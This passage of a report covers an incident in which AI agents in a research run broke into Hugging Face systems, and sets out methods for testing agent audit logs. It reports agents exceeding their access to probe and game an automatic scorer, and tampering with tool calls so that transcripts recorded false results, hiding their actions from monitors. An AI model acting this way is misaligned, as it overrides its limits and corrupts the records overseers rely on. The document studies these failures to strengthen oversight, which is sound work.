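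The agents' written reasoning changed the likely explanation of the attack. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives a similar account. METR concluded that most wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had already worked out the required answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. METR's explanation is probably better because it draws on what the agents wrote to themselves and one another before they acted. The commands and stolen files would look much the same under either explanation.

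However, agents had tampered with the way their tool calls ran in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command should have printed "REAL", but the transcript records "SPOOFTEST" because a different command ran instead. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. That could be true if OpenAI means that nobody altered the stored transcripts, but an accurate record of a false result would still mislead an investigator. METR saw only small tests of this kind of tampering but can't rule out better-hidden uses.

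### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI set the investigation to cover 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were, or the later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure. Readers therefore can't tell from the report whether the on-call staff made a reasonable decision on 27 June.

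The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators in such cases to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In this incident, the investigators could interview staff, and after two return visits they had the vast majority of the relevant messages and transcripts. But they couldn't run the main model, and their scope didn't include how its behaviour arose in training.

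The logs also contained so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". An automated search for altered tool calls missed those made by the agent that had started the message board. The investigators never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim quotations of the models' reasoning to thirty. METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

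METR and Redwood had their own reasons to focus on the agents' motives, since both study the risks of AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident "a major warning shot". Their report is still the best public evidence of why the agents acted as they did, but it isn't fully independent confirmation of OpenAI's account, because OpenAI supplied nearly all the data.

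### Missing records and ignored records

Some evidence was missing, but much of it existed and didn't lead to action:

| Evidence | Did a record exist? | What happened at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Message board, late May | Yes | A team noticed it, but response leaders didn't know about it in early July |
| New administrator accounts, 26 June | Probably | OpenAI reports no response before 5 July |
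| Port sweep, 27 June | Yes | Staff investigated and let the run continue |
| Refused connection, 9 July | Probably | OpenAI reports no alert |
| Agents' reasoning, July | Yes | Monitoring focused on internal coding agents, not research runs |
| Activity just before a container reset | Partly lost | The reset removed it from the transcript |
| Launchpad logs | Partly recovered | Hugging Face retrieved some of them |

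Staff already knew about the message board by 27 June, so more logging would not have changed the decision that day. The missing records mainly made the incident harder to reconstruct later. For example, container resets erased recent activity from the transcripts, while any messages the agent had posted stayed on the board. A recorder outside the container could have kept both the activity and the messages.

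Hugging Face may also have had an escalation problem. The agents broke in on a Saturday and kept their access until Monday. Hugging Face later improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this didn't happen during the break-in.

OpenAI claims that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI tested the system after it knew what to look for, and the report gives no false-alarm rate. A page alone wouldn't have been enough, because staff received the alert of 27 June and the break-in still happened.

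A new rule for responding to pages may therefore matter more. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the responders knew the alert was real, so under this rule they would have had to pause the run.

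## Testing whether an audit log works

OpenAI and Hugging Face found most of the gaps in their records only after the break-in. A company can look for such gaps earlier by having an outside assessor stage a run with known events and then compare the log with those events.

A log can exist and have the right format but still lack the evidence needed to review a decision. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether the records in each of 64 synthetic cases can answer questions about one decision, such as who acted and under what authority. Checks that looked only for a trace or a schema wrongly reported sufficient evidence in 75% of cases, and a check for a ledger did so in 50%. Solozobov's own method, which examines each property separately, never made this mistake, but its mean accuracy was only 56%. The 75% depends on how Solozobov damaged the records, so it isn't an estimate for real companies.

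*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that matching formats don't guarantee matching meanings either. For example, "success" has two meanings in Sharif's draft.

### The procedure

The assessor writes a script of actions, has a test agent carry them out with harmless accounts and the company's normal logging, and keeps a private list of what happened. The script should include several routes to the same effect. *Metis* (2026), a paper on controlling agents' tool calls, notes that an agent may be able to cause one effect through a file tool, a shell command, a plugin or an MCP service. A company might log changes made through the file tool but miss the same changes made through a shell command.

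| Part | What the assessor does | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Compares the log with records from the proxy, tool server and model provider | Every outside record has a match, and no audit record lacks one without a reason agreed beforehand |
| Integrity | Alters copies of the log and verifies them against an anchor | The verifier rejects every altered copy that the anchor covers and accepts the original |
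| Linkage | Traces outside effects back to the request and the responsible person | 59 of 59 randomly chosen effects |
| Classification | Injects denials, faults and policy-system failures | Every injected event has the right outcome in the log |
| Reconstruction | Gives the log to someone who did not see the run | Nine of ten questions answered correctly within an hour, with record identifiers |

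These thresholds are a matter of judgement. Nian and colleagues define metrics for similar properties, including the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, but they have no data on what score is good enough. The thresholds here are strict because a scripted run is easier to log than real work.

### Completeness

Comparing totals is a start, but a missing record and a duplicate cancel out. The assessor should therefore match individual records by their identifiers. Here is an invented result:

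| Outside source | Events in its records | Found in the audit log | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | 412 tool calls | 409 | The harness rejected three calls without saving them |
| Network proxy | 655 requests | 655 | None |
| Tool server | 188 calls | 187 | A script called the server directly |

This log fails the test. The direct call is the more serious gap because it shows that an agent can use the tool server without leaving an audit record.

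Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on coding harnesses. Their outside ledger contained the messages to and from the model, the processes that started and the files that changed. One program looked for ledger entries missing from the harness's record, and another looked for record entries missing from the ledger. On 84 runs, with the matching rules fixed beforehand, the programs found 64 of 66 planted alterations and flagged no unaltered record as containing invented material.

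Setting the rules beforehand matters because harnesses legitimately add some text. In another set of runs, the programs flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exemptions the researchers had named in advance. After the researchers added more exemptions, the programs flagged only one. An operator who can add exemptions after seeing the results could likewise dismiss a real gap.

The assessor should also check that the comparison can detect a mismatch. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from the wrong runs, the program flagged every record.

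An operator who controls the outside ledger could falsify it too. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. But a provider's copy can't show that a harness gave the model a false result. In a further test, a modified harness reported failing tests to the model as passing. The ledger also recorded the test program's exit code, which revealed the false report in all 11 runs in which tests failed.

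### Integrity

The assessor works on copies of the log and gets the anchor directly from the witness or timestamp service, because an operator could supply a false log with an anchor to match. The steps are:

1. Verify an untouched copy.
2. Edit, delete and swap records near the start, in the middle and at the very end.
3. Repeat these changes and recompute all the later hashes.
4. Cut off the end of the log, then separately remove a whole session.
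5. Write two different continuations of the same log, and check both against the anchor.

Without step 3, even an unsigned chain could pass the test. If the company claims its log also protects customers against the company itself, the assessor should repeat the test with the company's signing key.

A verifier needs a separate result for records written after the last anchor. The verifier in Bindschaedler and colleagues' Flight Recorder can return "incomplete" as well as "verified" and "tampered". An assessor should fail any verifier that reports unanchored records as fully verified.

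### Linkage

If the assessor picks the libparse download from the package host's log, they should be able to trace it to user-318 through the linked records. The sample has to come from outside systems, because a sample from the audit log would leave out every effect the log missed.

The number 59 comes from a short calculation. If a share *p* of all effects can't be traced, the chance that *n* randomly chosen traces all succeed is

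(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A log that fails for one effect in twenty (*p* = 5%) would pass a test of 59 traces (*n* = 59) just under 5% of the time. With only 20 traces, a log that fails for one effect in eight would still pass about 7% of the time.

A random sample may contain few difficult cases, so the assessor should add some, such as a scheduled job, a retried call and an action based on a memory from an earlier session.

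### Classification

To test the labels, the assessor needs to cause each failure and know its true cause. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) did this well for denials in *Permission Denied*. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under restrictions that Linux enforced and that the agents saw only as ordinary errors. Before each run, automatic probes confirmed that every restriction was active. Without such probes, an assessor might blame the log for missing a denial that never happened.

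To cause runtime errors, the assessor can switch off a mirror, kill a program or fill a disk. To cause policy evaluation failures, they can stop the policy service, delay its reply or make it return nonsense. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a proxy that asks the user for permission if a rule is missing, its classifier returns invalid output or an API fails. This default is safe as long as the log distinguishes these prompts from those that a rule required.

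The true labels have to come from the injection itself. The checklist for labelling failures by hand in *AgentRx* (2026) treats a 403 as a sign of a block and a refused connection as a sign of a system failure. This is reasonable for old logs, but a firewall rule can also cause a refused connection.

Labels for the agent's own behaviour need the same kind of test. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave agents maths problems and a calculator that sometimes returned corrupted results. Often the model silently replaced a wrong value without using the calculator again, so an automatic detector recorded that the model had not re-checked. An investigator who relied on that label might think the model had accepted the wrong value.

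#### A worked example

Suppose the assessor injects 300 denials and 500 runtime errors, and the company classifies them by matching words in the error text. The classifier labels 290 events as denials, 240 of them correctly.

| | Labelled denial | Labelled runtime error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True denial | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| True runtime error | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 290 | 510 | 800 |

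Precision is the share of the labelled denials that are real, and recall is the share of the real denials that the classifier found:

precision = 240 / 290 = 83%

recall = 240 / 300 = 80%

A dashboard would show 290 denials, close to the true 300, because the 50 false denials nearly offset the 60 missed ones.

The missed denials matter because a rule that looks for a denial followed by a workaround can't trigger without the denial. If 3 of the 300 denials belonged to security incidents and the classifier missed denials at random, there would be a 49% chance that it missed at least one of the 3. In practice the errors probably wouldn't be random. All 60 might come from a firewall that silently drops traffic, and then the company would miss every denial by that firewall. The harness may also retry the 60 forbidden actions, and engineers may look for a fault that doesn't exist.

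Precision also depends on the mix of events. Suppose production has 50 denials and 5,000 runtime errors a week, and the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates as in the test. It would find 40 denials and mislabel 500 errors as denials, so its precision would fall to about 7%. The assessor should therefore report the whole table.

### Reconstruction

The last part measures whether a person can use the log under pressure. For the build run, the questions could include:

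- Who asked for the work?
- Which component refused the first download, and under which version of which rule?
- How did the package eventually arrive?
- Did a person approve the second route?
- Which files changed outside the workspace?
- Was the agent's final report accurate?

At least one test question should be impossible to answer from the log. For example, the test could ask why an administrator gave sub-agents a looser rule when the log doesn't record the reason. The correct response is that the log doesn't contain the reason, and a confident guess should count as a failure.

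The test run should also be long, because someone who can answer the questions about an eight-step run by reading every step may be unable to answer them for a run with thousands of steps. Help Net Security calculates that reading the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion at one a minute would take twelve days without a break.

The assessor should grade the evidence separately from the answers. In Dai and colleagues' tests, three language models correctly named the fault an agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the harness's record, and in 17% or less when they had only the final code. But the models overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words.

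They were also poor at noticing alterations. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. A good reconstruction score therefore can't replace the completeness and integrity tests.

### Shah and Kathrotia's 240 runs

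The most detailed test of what an agent log must contain is probably Shah and Kathrotia's. They ran 120 harmless sequences of steps, which included approved risky actions, and 120 sequences with a planted fault. There were 20 of each kind of fault:

- An injected instruction arrived with a false label for its source.
- Compaction dropped one of the user's constraints.
- Merging memories removed the limits on how the agent could use a claim.
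- The agent reused an approval after a rollback.
- A rollback left old state in the model server's cache.
- A sub-agent exceeded its permissions or handled untrusted data improperly.

They compared OpenTelemetry-style spans, a log of tool calls, and their own records of every transfer of information in the harness. They tested their own records once with fixed checks only and once with those checks plus a language model that checked the summaries. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

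| Log | Faulty runs detected, of 120 | False alarms, of 120 | Faults traced to the exact step, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 28 (23.3%) | 42 (35.0%) | 13 (10.8%) |
| Tool calls only | 20 (16.7%) | 0 | 20 (16.7%) |
| Transfer records, fixed checks | 110 (91.7%) | 0 | 110 (91.7%) |
| Transfer records, fixed and model checks | 118 (98.3%) | 0 | 118 (98.3%) |

The fixed checks missed only ten runs, in which a summary lost a constraint but no identifier that a program could match. The model check caught eight of them. Most of the benefit therefore came from simple comparisons, which take almost no compute and whose results an attacker can't change with persuasive text.

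Shah and Kathrotia measured the overhead over 20,000 records, 2,500 for each type of transfer. Seven of the eight types took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds. Compaction took 81.6 microseconds because the software has to compare identifiers before and after it. The average record size ranged from 421 bytes for incoming content to 711 bytes for actions. These times exclude the model check, whose overhead and success rate on real failures are still unknown.

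Zero false alarms in 120 runs is also limited evidence, because the true rate could still be as high as 2.5% by the formula used for linkage. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day would get about 250 false alarms a day.

### What a designer's own test can show

Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults, designed the records to expose them and wrote the checks. Their test is good evidence that the mechanism works and that its fixed checks add little overhead, but weak evidence for how many faults the records would catch in a real company, where some faults will be of kinds nobody planned for. They also acknowledge that live models in production still need testing.

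Other evaluations have the same problem. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set, but they acknowledge that all their evidence comes from their own tools and that they haven't demonstrated a complete audit of any one system. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that no independent investigators took part in their query test.

Dai and colleagues also tested their own system, on tasks of at most seven minutes, but their test was much harder to pass. They fixed the rules in advance, then gave a language model those rules and the ledger and asked it to add false entries that the checks would miss. The checks caught all 65 attempts that used newly written text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. A one-line change to a stricter version of the check stopped all 50 attempts in the next round, although this version wrongly flagged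 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

An outside assessor can get a similar benefit by choosing the faults and keeping them secret until the run is over. The assessor's test can also be wrong. In Davidovich and colleagues' study, the original checker for one task marked all 36 runs under the strictest policy as failures, but a corrected checker passed 29 of them. Someone should examine every failure by hand before the company starts rebuilding its log.

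### Symptoms of a failing log

Between full tests, some problems are visible in the log itself:

| Symptom | Possible causes | First check |
|---|---|---|
| The chain verifies, but hours are missing | The recorder stopped, or someone deleted records and resealed the chain | Compare the proxy's log and the witness's record count for those hours |
| Denials fall to zero after a software update | A field has a new name, the error text changed, or the policy is no longer active | Send a request that the policy must refuse |
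| Results have no authorisations | Actions bypassed the check, or a log lost records | Look for the same actions at the enforcement point |
| Tool calls have no results | The harness crashed, or it doesn't record cancelled and denied calls | Find out whether the actions took effect |
| Every action has the same user | The agents share a service account | Trace one action to the person who requested it |
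| Long outputs all end at the same length | The recorder cuts off large records | Log an output of known size |
| Records per tool call fall when the system is busy | A full buffer is dropping records | Check the count of dropped records |

*Metis* labels a tool call without a result a "closure defect" and treats it as a fault even if the agent finished its task. This is a good rule for an audit log, because an investigator can't tell from a correct final answer what happened to the unfinished call.

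If denials suddenly stop appearing in the log, the cause may be a failure in the policy or the logging rather than better agent behavior. The company can check for this by having a test agent request a forbidden host every hour and raising an alert if the log doesn't contain the denial within five minutes. If the request succeeds, the policy has failed. If the proxy refuses it but no denial appears in the log, the logging has failed. This check covers only one rule and one route, so the company should also repeat the full test after any major change to the model, the harness or the policy system.
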